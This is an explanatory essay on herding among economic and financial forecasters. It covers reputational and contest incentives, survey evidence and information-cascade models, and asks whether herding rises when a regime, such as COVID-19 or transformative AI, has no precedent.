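# Do forecasters herd more when the regime has no precedent?

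## What herding means, and what makes a regime unprecedented

Herding in forecasting means publishing a forecast closer to other people's than one's own information warrants. Economists have studied it mainly among professional forecasters of growth, inflation, exchange rates and company earnings, because magazines, central banks and finance ministries have collected their forecasts for decades. Most of these collectors also publish the mean or median of the group's forecasts, which is called the consensus forecast. The members of the group may still disagree, since a consensus of 2% growth may stand for forty people who all expect 2% or for forty people whose forecasts are spread between −1% and 5%.

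People rely on a consensus forecast most when they have little else to go on. In an ordinary year, a finance ministry can check the average growth forecast against its own model and the last few business cycles. In the autumn of 2008 or the spring of 2020, the model and past cycles were much less useful, so the average of forty experts' forecasts looked more attractive. Its reliability depended partly on how the forty made their forecasts. If forecasters herd more when the past is a poor guide, a consensus contains the least independent information when its users need it most, and the narrow range of forecasts falsely reassures them. But without a reliable past to go on, forecasters may instead disagree more, or even exaggerate their differences.

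### Four ways for forecasts to look alike

Similar forecasts are weak evidence of herding, because forecasters can agree for several reasons other than copying. The most obvious is that they read the same data. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, argue that forecasters who start from the same beliefs, see the same public information and report honestly should all publish the same number. Investors can also act alike without copying one another. If interest rates jump and many funds sell shares that week, each may simply be reacting to the rates. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, call this "spurious herding" and warn that it may be impossible to distinguish from real herding in market data.

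Forecasters may also share a model. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters is a quarterly poll of about forty forecasters, now run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. *Surveys of Professionals* (Clements, Rich and Tracy, 2022) reports that when the organisers asked the panel about methods, most members described using a mathematical or computer model plus their own adjustments. Models that economists fit to the same few decades of data will tend to fail together when the economy leaves the range of those data. A shared model is therefore a bigger worry in a new regime, and it can produce a tight cluster of wrong forecasts even if no forecaster looks at another's forecast.

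Forecasters can also move towards each other through honest learning. A forecaster who sees that her colleagues expect less growth than she does has good reason to move towards them, since they may know things she doesn't. Meade and Driver (2023), in *Differing behaviours of forecasters of UK GDP growth*, cite earlier work in which the average forecast was more accurate than most of the individual forecasters. But such learning can make the consensus less accurate. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* examines forecasts of 1,317 quarterly earnings announcements by 471 firms. Users who had looked at the page for an announcement before forecasting were more accurate individually, but the consensus became less accurate, probably because they discarded useful information of their own.

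A group of honest learners can go badly wrong. Bikhchandani and Sharma imagine 100 investors, of whom 20 think an emerging market is worth entering and 80 do not. If they pooled their views, they would stay out. But if they decide one after another and the first few happen to be optimists, some of the pessimists conclude that those investors must know something and follow them, and soon most of the 100 are in. Economists call it an information cascade when people follow earlier choices regardless of their own information.

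In all of these cases people act on their best estimate, which is the forecast they would give if only accuracy counted, after weighing everything they know, including what others have said. Herding is the only source of similarity in which they depart from that estimate. A forecaster herds when she publishes a number closer to the consensus than her best estimate, perhaps because she fears standing out, and anti-herds when she publishes one further away. She is not herding if she publishes what she sincerely believes, even if she misjudges how much her own information is worth.

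Many researchers use "herding" loosely, and Meade and Driver found no agreed definition among those they collected from ten studies. The narrow sense is close to that of Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), who described an analyst biasing a forecast away from her best estimate and towards the consensus. Bikhchandani and Sharma count anyone whose decision changes on learning what others have done, including honest followers in a cascade. Clement and Tse (2005) classified analysts' revisions only by their position. They called a forecast "bold" if it was above both the analyst's previous forecast and the consensus, or below both, and herding otherwise. By that rule, an analyst who had forecast 3.5% when the consensus was 2%, and who cuts her forecast to 3% because of bad news, has herded, even though she may not have biased her forecast towards the consensus. Two studies can therefore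 reach opposite conclusions about similar behaviour, which seems to explain a good part of the conflict in this literature.

### Weighing the consensus against one's own information

How far an honest forecaster should move towards the others depends on how good their information is compared with hers. The usual measure of quality is precision, which is one divided by the variance of a piece of information. Let *c* be the consensus, with precision *p*, and let *s* be the forecaster's private signal (what her own data and analysis point to before she looks at anyone else), with precision *q*. If the errors in the two are normally distributed and independent of each other, her best estimate is

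(*p* · *c* + *q* · *s*) / (*p* + *q*).

Each number is weighted in proportion to its precision. Ottaviani and Sørensen use the same formula as their benchmark for an honest forecast, but replace the consensus with the mean of the forecasters' common prior belief.

If the consensus forecast for growth is 2%, a forecaster's private signal is 4%, and the two are equally precise, the forecaster's best estimate is 3%. A forecaster who publishes 2.5% is herding, and one who publishes 3.5% is anti-herding.

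An outsider, though, sees only the published number and the consensus, so a forecast of 2.5% could be herding, honest or anti-herding. If the consensus deserves three times the weight of the private signal, the best estimate is 2.5%, and the forecaster who publishes it is honest. If it deserves seven times the weight, the best estimate is 2.25%, and publishing 2.5% is anti-herding. The independence condition also matters, because a forecaster whose signal comes partly from the data behind the consensus will count those data twice if she applies the formula unadjusted.

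Forecasts usually move less than the things they predict, and the formula shows that honest weighing is enough to produce this pattern. In the example with equal precisions, if growth comes in at 4%, private signals will centre on 4% and honest forecasts on 3%, so the group as a whole will miss on the side of the consensus without any shading. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that the press often mistakes this pattern for herd behaviour. Smooth forecasts alone do not prove herding, so the standard tests, including the S statistic, rely on subtler patterns in the errors.

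A new regime changes the precision of both the forecaster's own signal and the consensus. If her model has stopped working, she should trust her signal less and move towards the consensus. But if the consensus is weeks old or rests on the same broken models, she should move away from it. If its precision drops to a third of her signal's, her honest forecast in the example is 3.5%. Moving towards or away from the consensus during a crisis is therefore not in itself evidence of herding or independence. One would have to know how precise the consensus was at the time, which is especially hard in unprecedented conditions.

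### Disagreement is a different thing from uncertainty

Disagreement, the spread of different people's forecasts of the same quantity, is distinct from forecast uncertainty, the spread of outcomes that one forecaster thinks possible. Ten forecasters may all predict 2% while each would be unsurprised by anything from −2% to 6%. Newspapers often confuse the two by treating a wide range of forecasts as a sign that nobody knows what will happen.

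Zarnowitz and Lambros (1987), in *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction*, used survey data to distinguish disagreement among forecasters from each forecaster's own uncertainty. (They use "consensus" to mean the degree of agreement, a sense that is now less common.) The survey asked forecasters of US inflation and output for single numbers and for the probabilities of different ranges, so they could compare the spread across forecasters with the spread of each forecaster's own probabilities. Disagreement tended to understate uncertainty.

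The weighting rule explains how disagreement among forecasters can differ from each forecaster's own uncertainty. Suppose every forecaster sees the same earlier consensus and has her own independent signal. Their best estimates then differ only because their signals differ, and the standard deviation of those estimates is √*q* / (*p* + *q*). Each forecaster's own uncertainty, also as a standard deviation, is 1 / √(*p* + *q*). The table gives both in percentage points for some invented precisions, where a precision of 1 means a typical error of one point.

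| Conditions | *p* | *q* | Disagreement | Forecast uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| The consensus becomes less reliable | 0.25 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| The same, and everyone herds a quarter of the way to the consensus | 0.25 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Private signals become less reliable | 1 | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.95 |

The spread of forecasts alone is a very weak guide to herding or uncertainty. If a crisis makes the consensus less reliable, forecasters rely more on their own signals and disagreement rises. It still rises, from 0.50 to 0.60, if each forecaster also moves a quarter of the way towards the consensus, so herding can increase in a crisis even as forecasts spread out. If the crisis mainly makes private signals less reliable, disagreement falls to 0.29, although nobody is herding and everyone is less sure than before.

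Disagreement tends to grow in bad times. Meade and Driver cite evidence that forecasters of US growth and inflation disagree more in recessions. In *Business Week*'s annual growth forecasts for 1972 to 2004, Ottaviani and Sørensen found a wider spread in years when the consensus missed by more. Each extra point of error went with about a tenth of a point of extra spread, though the estimate is imprecise (0.105, with a standard error of 0.058). They read this as what honest forecasters would do when public information is scarce. Judging by the table, the result fits that reading but would also fit moderate herding.

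Disagreement among forecasters is also a poor measure of uncertainty. Clements and colleagues reviewed studies comparing the two and found mixed evidence of a link in the US survey and little in the European Central Bank's. For the Bank of England's survey, one team found a strong link once it included the years of the global financial crisis, but most of that link came from the first months of the crisis. Using disagreement to measure uncertainty is a further problem in studies of herding, because herding itself narrows the spread of published forecasts.

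### Grading the cases by precedent

A regime is unprecedented when no past episodes resemble the present closely enough to estimate a model or a base rate. Forecasters then don't know the odds of different outcomes, a condition economists call ambiguity, and often can't be sure they have the right model of the process, which is model uncertainty. A volatile regime can still have precedents. If an exchange rate has swung widely every month for thirty years, a forecaster can use that record to estimate sensible odds for the next month. A recession of a familiar kind also has precedents. Its timing may surprise everyone, but once it has begun, forecasters can look up how output, jobs and prices behaved in earlier ones.

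Precedent is a matter of degree, and it depends on the quantity in question. An ordinary recession has many precedents. The 2008 crisis is harder to classify. It brought the first persistent nationwide fall in US property values since the Second World War, the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers and rescue programmes with no close precedent. Yet Stock and Watson (2012), in *Disentangling the Channels of the 2007–09 Recession*, found that the shocks were larger versions of old ones and that the broad economy in most cases responded to them as it had before. They summarised the common movements of 200 US economic series in six factors and estimated the relationships on data up to the third quarter of 2007. The same factors could account for what came next, without a new "financial crisis" factor.

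That is a reason to call 2008 a partial break, with two reservations. First, Stock and Watson computed the factors for the crisis years from data for those same years, so their result shows how the economy responded to the shocks, not that a forecaster in September 2008 could have guessed their size. Second, they wrote in 2012, and herding depends on how the situation looked to forecasters at the time. The European Central Bank's survey, in which forecasters assign probabilities to a fixed set of ranges, gives some evidence of that. Clements and colleagues report that in the first quarter of 2009, because the survey's designers had not allowed for such bad outcomes, growth forecasters put so much probability in the lowest, open-ended range that researchers can hardly calculate their uncertainty.

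COVID-19 was a sharper break, at least for economists. Earlier recessions offered little guidance because governments were now closing the economy on purpose. From the second quarter of 2020, the organisers of both the US and the European surveys extended and widened some of their answer ranges. Epidemiologists were somewhat better placed because they had equations for the spread of infection and records of earlier epidemics, but they had no good estimates for this virus or for how people would change their behaviour. Their position improved quickly as new counts of cases and deaths arrived each week. By 2021, someone forecasting next month's deaths had a year of data to learn from, so the pandemic is too broad to treat as a single regime.

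Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy or society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, has the least precedent of the four. The industrial revolution is the nearest comparison, but a single case from two centuries ago is not enough to estimate a base rate. Forecasters can extend trends in computing power or test scores, but they have no completed case that links such trends to a transformed economy. They also don't get the weekly corrections that epidemiologists had.

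Hardly any research on herding measures precedent directly. Most studies measure uncertainty, usually in ways that track turbulence. In *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, Allayioti and Garratt tested an unusually wide range of measures, using forecasts of nine currencies against the dollar, some running from the mid-1990s to 2024. The measures included the spread of forecasts, currency and stock-market volatility, several indices of policy uncertainty, a measure of macroeconomic uncertainty and one of geopolitical risk. They found little sign that any of these explains herding or anti-herding. This is decent evidence against the idea that forecasters herd more whenever conditions are turbulent. It is much weaker evidence about novelty, because none of the measures distinguishes a month that was only turbulent from one that had no precedent, and unprecedented months are rare even in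 thirty years of data.

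## Reputation and prizes as reasons to herd or to stand apart

A forecaster who herds gives up some accuracy, and economists have mostly looked to her career for what she gains in return. Employers and clients can't see how good her information is, so they infer her ability from her forecasts, her rivals' forecasts and eventually the outcome. If a forecast other than her best estimate would make her look more able, she has a reason to publish it.

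### Sharing the blame

The best-known model of this kind is in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990). Two managers, A and B, decide in turn whether to invest. Each is either able or poor at judging investments, and neither knows which type they are. Each receives a private signal, good or bad, about whether the investment will pay off, but the signal is informative only if the manager is able. B sees A's decision before making her own. Both care only about how able employers will think they are after seeing both decisions and the result.

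The crucial assumption is that able managers tend to make the same mistakes, because they look at the same evidence and are all misled when something unforeseeable happens. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, describes them as observing "a piece of the same truth", while poor managers each see their own noise. Disagreement between managers A and B therefore makes both look less able.

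An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose the investment is equally likely to succeed or fail, and each manager has an even chance of being able. An able manager's signal is right 80% of the time and a poor one's 50%. The table gives the probability the market would assign to B being able if it believed both managers followed their signals.

| Result | Able managers always see the same signal | All signals are independent |
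|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Both wrong | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Only B right | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Only B wrong | 0.13 | 0.29 |

When able managers see the same signal, being wrong alone nearly ruins manager B's reputation, while being wrong along with others does it little harm. Being right alone also helps her reputation less than being right along with others.

Now suppose A invests and B's signal is bad. The two signals cancel out, so B thinks success and failure equally likely. If she follows her signal and stays out, her reputation will average one third. If she copies A, it will average about 0.56, so she copies. Once the market realises that B would copy A whatever her signal, it learns nothing from her decision and leaves her reputation at 0.5, which is still better than one third. She would copy A even if failure cost more than success earned, although her own best estimate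 would then favour staying out.

When the signals are independent, only B's own success or failure affects her reputation, which averages 0.45 whether or not she copies A. Scharfstein and Stein concluded that herding requires correlated signals. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that the two choices are equal only if the investment starts with exactly even odds. If its initial chance of success is 60%, B still puts it at 60% after the two signals cancel. Copying A then gives her an average reputation of 0.48 and staying out gives 0.42, so she copies even with independent signals. Correlation strengthens the motive to herd but isn't generally necessary for it.

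Reputational herding weakens when managers know something about their own ability. In the example with even odds and a shared signal, herding breaks down if some managers have private reasons to put the probability that they are able above two thirds. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* adds that a high reputation should reduce herding, because it makes people more confident in their own signals and protects them from the effects of a bad outcome.

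How a new regime affects the reputational motive to herd depends on whether able forecasters make the same errors. If a shock misleads them all in the same way, a shared error is easier to excuse than a lone one. If they instead respond by building quite different models, disagreement is no longer a sign of incompetence, and forecasters gain less from copying each other.

### Shading towards what everyone expects

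Growth forecasts are numbers rather than yes-or-no decisions, and forecasters often submit them at the same time. Ottaviani and Sørensen built their 2006 model for that case. In their model, a forecaster has a reason to depart from her best estimate even if she has no rival to copy. Everyone starts from the same public expectation, the prior mean *m*, which has precision *p*. In practice, *m* will often be close to the last published consensus. The forecaster also has a private signal *s* with precision *q*. Her best estimate is *m* + *w*(*s* − *m*), where *w* = *q* / (*p* + *q*) is the weight her signal deserves.

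Suppose her clients assume that she publishes exactly that. She can then reason as follows.

1. From any forecast *f*, the clients can work back to the signal that an honest forecaster must have had, which is *m* + (*f* − *m*) / *w*.
2. When the outcome arrives, they will compare it with that signal. The closer the two are, the abler they will think her.
3. She expects the outcome to be near her best estimate, not near *s*. So she would like the clients to believe that her signal was *m* + *w*(*s* − *m*).
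4. An honest forecaster with that signal would publish *m* + *w* · *w*(*s* − *m*). She therefore publishes *m* + *w*²(*s* − *m*).

This matches the formula in the paper, which puts a weight of *w*² on the signal and 1 − *w*² on the prior mean. In effect she discounts her signal twice, once because it is noisy and once to hide how noisy it is. For a prior mean of 2% and a signal of 4%, the results are:

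| *w* | Best estimate | Published forecast | Shading, in points | Share of the distance from *m* given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.40 | 2.08 | 0.32 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 3.60 | 3.28 | 0.32 | 20% |

The share given up is always 1 − *w*. A vague prior raises *w* and weakens the motive, and with no prior information at all she would be honest. Poor private signals lower *w* and strengthen the motive, at least as a proportion. (In percentage points the shading is largest at *w* = 0.5, because someone with a very poor signal has little to hold back.)

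The loss of precedent makes both the prior and private signals less precise. If both precisions fall to a quarter of their old values, *w* doesn't change, and neither does the share given up. Reputation alone therefore doesn't determine whether forecasters herd more in an unprecedented regime. They would shade more if their own models lost proportionally more precision than the public expectation, and less if the public expectation lost more.

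Clients may also notice the shading and start to correct for it. The forecaster then has a reason to shade further, and Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that no equilibrium exists in which she fully reveals her signal. Vaguer communication can survive in equilibrium. In the simplest case, she reveals only whether her signal was above or below the prior mean. With *m* = 2 and both precisions equal to 1, "above" means a forecast of 2.56 and "below" means one of 1.44. Two forecasters with best estimates of 3 and 2.1 would both publish 2.56. Such forecasts are imprecise but not shaded. They are right on average, so a test for bias towards the consensus would find none.

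The *w*² formula thus describes forecasters whose clients take their forecasts at face value. Ottaviani and Sørensen argue that some of the pull remains if clients are not fully rational, or if the forecaster cares about accuracy as well as reputation. Naive clients seem more likely in a new regime, where clients have had little chance to learn how forecasters behave. In the model, clients can induce a forecaster to publish her best estimate by committing in advance to judge her only by the size of her error.

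This argument assumes that the forecaster knows no more about her own ability than her clients do. Better forecasters have more accurate signals, so their best estimates tend to be further from the prior mean. A forecaster who knows she is good can therefore advertise her ability by moving her forecast even further from that mean. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, note that this effect almost disappears when the outcome is highly uncertain beforehand, which leaves a bias towards the prior mean. A vague prior therefore weakens both the motive to shade forecasts towards the mean and one of the main incentives not to.

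### Prizes for standing apart

Much of the public notices which forecaster came first but doesn't study forecasters' records closely. The *Wall Street Journal*, for example, typically writes up the most accurate forecaster in its twice-yearly forecasting contest.

In a contest with many entrants, a forecaster has to consider both her chance of being right and the number of people who will share the prize if she is. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that these considerations push her away from the consensus. At her best estimate, a small step away from the prior mean hardly changes her chance of winning. But it noticeably reduces the number of rivals who would win with her, because their forecasts cluster around the prior mean. When everyone reasons this way, the weight that each puts on her private signal settles at

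(√(*q*² + 4*pq*) − *q*) / (2*p*),

which is always more than *w*. With a prior mean of 2 and a signal of 4, contestants would publish 2.78, 3.24 and 3.66 for *w* = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, when their best estimates are 2.4, 3.0 and 3.6. The exaggeration is largest when private signals are poor, which is also when a forecaster with naive clients gives up the largest share of her own view. A regime that mainly damages private signals should therefore magnify whichever distortion was already winning.

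Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, consider the extreme case in which all forecasters have the same information and beliefs. Some of their customers follow accuracy closely, while occasional users go to whoever did best last time. In equilibrium, the distribution of forecasts resembles the true probabilities of the outcomes. If everyone privately gives a recession a 10% chance, about a tenth of them will predict one. They will usually be wrong, but when they are right they will have few rivals for the new business. An outsider would see disagreement even though the forecasters all hold the same beliefs.

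The model also implies that forecasters whose pay depends most on publicity stray furthest from the consensus, and Laster and colleagues report evidence for this. If a crisis widens the range of outcomes everyone thinks possible, published forecasts should spread out too. Disagreement would then be a good measure of uncertainty, but only because forecasters were not publishing their best estimates.

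### Whether a crisis raises the prize or the penalty

Most forecasters presumably care about both reputation and prizes. Marinovic and colleagues combine the two in one model, where θ measures how much reputation matters relative to the prize. The two pulls cancel only if

θ = *pq* / (2(*p* + *q*)).

Above that value the forecaster herds, and below it she anti-herds.

The threshold falls when both precisions fall, so a forecaster who used to exaggerate can start to herd without any change in her priorities. With θ = 0.1, a prior mean of 2 and a signal of 4, her best estimate is 3 whenever the two precisions are equal. If both are 1, the threshold is 0.25 and she exaggerates a little, publishing 3.14. If both drop to 0.25, the threshold is about 0.06 and she herds, publishing 2.84.

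Of the models described here, this one comes closest to predicting that forecasters herd more when they have no precedent. In the model, the loss of reputation grows with the square of the gap between the outcome and the signal that clients infer. These gaps are larger in a crisis, so the expected penalty for standing out rises while the prize stays the same. The effect would disappear if clients judged each error against the errors that were normal for the period, but the mathematics can't settle whether they do.

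A crisis may also increase the reward for standing apart, since a lone correct call could bring years of publicity. That would favour anti-herding, especially by forecasters with little reputation to lose. Marinovic and colleagues cite some studies in which herding increased with uncertainty and with the length of the forecast horizon, and another in which low-skilled analysts became significantly bolder as uncertainty grew. Perhaps a crisis makes established forecasters more cautious but tempts weak ones to gamble, which would explain both results.

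In ordinary data, the prize seems to matter more than reputation. Marinovic and colleagues fitted their model to *Business Week*'s growth forecasts for 1972 to 2004 and estimated that forecasters put a weight of 0.27 on their private signals, about twice the honest weight of 0.13. They could not reject the hypothesis that reputation played no part. I would not rely heavily on the exact numbers, though.

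The model treats each year's growth as an independent draw from a fixed distribution, so it counts news that every forecaster had read as private information. Overconfident forecasters would produce the same pattern even without a prize. A single average over 33 years can't show what happened in the few years without a precedent.

### Evidence from careers and anonymous surveys

If forecasters herd to protect their reputations, those with the least established reputations should herd most. Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, found roughly this pattern in the *Business Week* survey. As forecasters became older and more established, their forecasts moved further from the consensus and became less accurate. According to the University of Chicago Magazine, the gap between their growth forecasts and the consensus widened by 0.22 percentage points for every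 ten years of experience.

Forecasters who stayed with one employer changed little over their careers. Forecasts became much more scattered among 11 people who had founded consulting firms under their own names, and Lamont's explanation was that owners want publicity more than employees do. This supports the contest theory at least as well as it supports the reputation models, in which forecasters become less afraid to stand apart as they age.

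The age pattern is not well established. In *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, Stark (1997) repeated Lamont's test on the Philadelphia survey and got contradictory results, though a difference in method between the surveys may explain the conflict. The evidence is more consistent among stock analysts and fund managers. Marinovic and colleagues cite several studies in which experienced analysts herd less, and Ottaviani and Sørensen cite one in which older fund managers invest more boldly.

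If reputation causes herding, anonymous forecasts should be more spread out than named ones. The Philadelphia survey publishes individual forecasts under code numbers, so they can't affect a forecaster's reputation. Marinovic and colleagues did find more dispersion in this survey than in *Business Week*'s. But they also report that, according to people in the industry, forecasters often send the anonymous survey the same numbers they have already prepared for publication.

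Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, give direct evidence of such recycling and argue that the recycled forecasts still reflect the incentives forecasters face in public. In the Philadelphia survey, forecasters gave too little weight to the previous consensus and too much to the rest of their information, as people would if they wanted to stand out. Gemmi and Valchev found no such bias in the Federal Reserve's internal forecasts, which the Fed releases only after five years. The comparison suggests that incentives matter, but Fed economists also differ from commercial forecasters in other ways. Broer and Kohlhas, in *Forecaster Misbehavior*, also found that forecasters in the same survey overreact to both public and private information, and they consider overconfidence as an alternative to strategic explanations.

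A German survey suggests the opposite. Rangvid, Schmeling and Schrimpf (2009), in *Higher-Order Beliefs Among Professional Stock Market Forecasters*, studied 453 forecasters who said between 1991 and 2008 whether they expected share prices to rise, fall or stay the same over six months. The organisers published only the average forecast. Even so, when the previous average rose by two standard deviations, a forecaster became about 14 percentage points more likely to predict a rise in the US market, compared with an overall rate of 39%. Younger forecasters followed the average more closely than older ones.

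Rangvid and colleagues rule out reputation as a motive because outsiders never saw the individual answers. They suggest instead that forecasters expect other people's opinions to move share prices. A forecaster who follows the average for that reason is giving her best estimate and isn't herding. But if German forecasters, too, give surveys the same forecasts they give their clients, anonymity does not rule out reputation. Either way, the finding that younger forecasters follow the consensus more closely complicates the career evidence. They may do so because they think the consensus matters or that others know more, rather than because they fear for their careers.

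### When forecasters publish probabilities

*Herding in Probabilistic Forecasts* (Satopää, Jia and Keppo, 2021) models experts who publish a whole probability distribution instead of the single number assumed so far. Each expert puts a share *r* of her effort into resembling her colleagues and the rest into accuracy. She measures her distance from a colleague by how much worse her distribution would perform than his if his were correct.

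A forecaster who herds moves the centre of her distribution towards the public information, as in the earlier models. She also widens the distribution, because a narrow one would do very badly if her colleagues' distributions were centred elsewhere. Herding forecasters therefore publish distributions with centres that are too similar and variances that are too large.

In an example from Satopää and colleagues, herding is strong (*r* = 0.75), the private signal is 0 with a precision of 1, and public information points to 1. For comparison, the table adds the figures for honest forecasts.

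| Precision of public information | Honest mean | Published mean | Honest standard deviation | Published standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 1.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.98 | 2.26 |

When public information is poor, herding barely moves the mean of a forecast but more than doubles its standard deviation. In an unprecedented regime, herding might therefore show up mainly as excessive caution. Each forecaster's published range would overstate her own uncertainty, which is the opposite of the overconfidence that some users worry about when a group herds.

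The published version, *Herding in Probabilistic Forecasts* (2022), applies the model to the European Central Bank's survey and the Philadelphia survey. On average, experts put about 19% of their effort into making similar forecasts. Estimated herding rose from 1999 to 2007, dropped sharply during the 2007–2009 financial crisis and then rose again until 2019. Taken at face value, the drop is evidence against the idea that forecasters herd more when precedents fail.

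This evidence is not strong. The model does not allow *r* to be negative, so it can't detect anti-herding, and it would attribute wide distributions to herding even when underconfidence alone caused them. When Satopää and colleagues tested it on held-out forecasts, it beat a version without herding in only 45% of the European cases and 57% of the American ones, though it did much better where estimated herding was high. The estimates also depend on the variances of individual forecasts, which are unreliable for growth in early 2009 because the European survey's lowest range was open-ended.

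## Ambiguity and model uncertainty as reasons to follow others

When a regime has no precedent, a forecaster may move towards the consensus because she no longer trusts her own analysis, even if she has no reputation to protect or prize to win. Whether she should do so depends on how much the lack of precedent should also reduce her trust in the consensus.

### When moving towards the consensus is honest

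This example again uses a consensus of 2% growth and a private signal of 4%, each with a precision of 1, so the best estimate is 3%. The table shows what happens when a new regime cuts the precision of the signal, the consensus or both to 0.25. Disagreement is in percentage points and is calculated, as before, for forecasters whose signals have independent errors.

| What loses precision | Weight on own signal | Best estimate | Disagreement |
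|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 3.0 | 0.50 |
| Her own signal | 20% | 2.4 | 0.40 |
| The consensus | 80% | 3.6 | 0.80 |
| Both | 50% | 3.0 | 1.00 |

A forecaster has reason to move towards the consensus only if she believes her own information has lost proportionally more of its value than the crowd's. Believing that nobody knows anything doesn't justify staying near the average. If her information and the crowd's have lost value equally, her best estimate stays at 3%, but disagreement doubles because everyone's signals have become more scattered.

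Shared errors change the calculation. Suppose a forecaster can see the average signal of forty colleagues, and all forty-one signals, including hers, have independent errors with a variance of 1. The average then has a precision of 40, and she should give her own signal a weight of about 2%. Now suppose they all use a model that fails in the new regime, which adds the same error, also with a variance of 1, to every signal. The precision of the average falls from 40 to about 1, while the precision of her own signal only halves. If she applied the weighting rule as if the errors were still independent, she would raise the weight on her own signal to 34%.

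She would be wrong to do so, and should keep the weight at 2%. Both numbers contain the shared error, so no mixture of them can remove it, and the average is still the best way to reduce the other errors. Honest forecasters can therefore stay close to a consensus that they all know to be poor. A forecaster needs information that doesn't depend on the broken model to have a good reason to leave it.

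### How a run of similar calls stops carrying information

Forecasters usually see what others have published but not the information behind it. Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992) and a paper by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch from the same year showed that this can stop a group from learning even if everyone in it is rational.

Suppose forecasters announce one after another whether they expect a recession. The initial odds are even, and each forecaster has a private signal that is right 60% of the time. The first forecaster's signal points to a recession, and she says so. The second can infer her signal from her forecast. If his own signal agrees, he also predicts a recession, and if it disagrees, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose he predicts a recession too.

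The third forecaster has seen two predictions of a recession. The probability of that pattern is 48% if a recession is coming and 28% if it isn't, so before looking at her own data she puts the chance of a recession at 63%. A contrary signal would lower this only to 53%, so she would still predict a recession. The fourth forecaster knows that the third would have predicted a recession whatever her data showed, so he learns nothing from her prediction and faces the same choice she did. The same is true of everyone after him, so a hundred forecasters may agree because of the first two predictions alone.

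Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, give a formula for the probability that such a cascade settles on the right answer. If each signal is right with probability *a*, it is

*a*(*a* + 1) / (2(1 − *a* + *a*²)).

The table applies it to three levels of accuracy and also shows the chance that the first two forecasters agree, which is enough to start a cascade.

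| Accuracy of each signal | Chance that a cascade starts with the third forecaster | Chance that the eventual cascade is right |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 75% | 51.3% |
| 60% | 76% | 63.2% |
| 80% | 84% | 85.7% |

If forecasters could see one another's signals, a large group would be almost certain to get the answer right. When they see only the predictions, they gain at best less than half of that improvement over a lone forecaster's accuracy, and almost none of it when signals are poor. Yet poor signals hardly delay the cascade. Private signals are likely to be weak in an unprecedented regime, and the group would then agree about as fast as in normal times while being little more accurate than one forecaster alone.

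A respected expert can make the group less accurate. If the first forecaster's signal were right 61% of the time instead of 60%, everyone would follow her immediately, and the group would be right 61% of the time instead of 63%. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that the judges of the ancient Hebrew high court voted from most junior to most senior, which kept the senior judges from swaying the others.

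Loss of precedent can also end a cascade. Forecasters in a cascade know that it rests on very little information, so modest public news, or even a suspicion that conditions have changed, may overturn it. In the 60% example, a later forecaster would go back to her own data if she thought there was more than a 24% chance that the old state of the economy had given way to a new one, which was equally likely to be a recession or not. Forecasters may therefore be unusually independent at the start of a new regime. Another cascade can form afterwards, perhaps on the wrong answer.

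### Numbers reveal more than yes-or-no calls

The main objection to applying this theory to economic forecasts is that a growth forecast is a number. A forecaster whose data are slightly worse than expected can publish 2.3% instead of 2.4%, and others can infer what she saw from the change. If the shared prior and every forecaster's signal each have a precision of 1, the tenth forecaster should give her own signal a weight of one eleventh. Her forecast will be close to the ninth one, but it will still contain her information, so the group keeps learning.

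Chari and Kehoe (2002), in *On the Robustness of Herds*, describe this objection as one of two "apparently devastating critiques" of the early models. They argue that herds return even when investors can choose how much to invest, as long as they can also choose when to act. This condition fits some forecasting reasonably well, since commercial forecasters can often wait to see what others publish before revising.

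Part of the theory still holds when people choose in a fixed order. In Banerjee's model, people could choose any number between 0 and 1, and wrong cascades still occurred because he rewarded only the exact number. If an earlier person may have found that number, choosing a slightly different one gains nothing and loses the chance of the reward. Economic forecasters rarely face such a rule, since a near miss usually counts as a success.

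Rounding is a more realistic problem. With the precisions above, the fortieth forecaster in a sequence gives her own signal a weight of 1/41. If she publishes to the nearest tenth of a point and starts from a figure that is already round, her signal has to differ from that figure by about two points before her published number changes. Weak signals make this worse. Bikhchandani and colleagues simulate people who choose among evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1 to match a state that is either 0 or 1, and who lose more the further away they are. When signals are right 51% of the time, the first person chooses a number at or near one half and everyone else follows, even if the number of choices increases from 3 to 49.

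Forecasters may also stop gathering information. If getting private information takes even a little effort or money, people who can see many earlier choices eventually stop collecting their own. The effort is probably greatest in a new regime, because building a model for an unfamiliar shock takes more work than re-running an old one. A small consulting firm might sensibly take its pandemic forecast from the consensus. It wouldn't be herding in the narrow sense, because it would be publishing its best estimate, but it would add no new information to the average.

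Full cascades are therefore unlikely among people who publish precise numbers. Slow learning is much more plausible, though Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that in practice it can be impossible to tell it apart from learning that has stopped. The original theory applies more directly to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a recession has begun.

### Guarding against the worst case

In all of these models, people know how good everyone else's information is, but forecasters in a new regime often don't. A forecaster may not know whether a colleague who predicts a collapse has found something important or is guessing.

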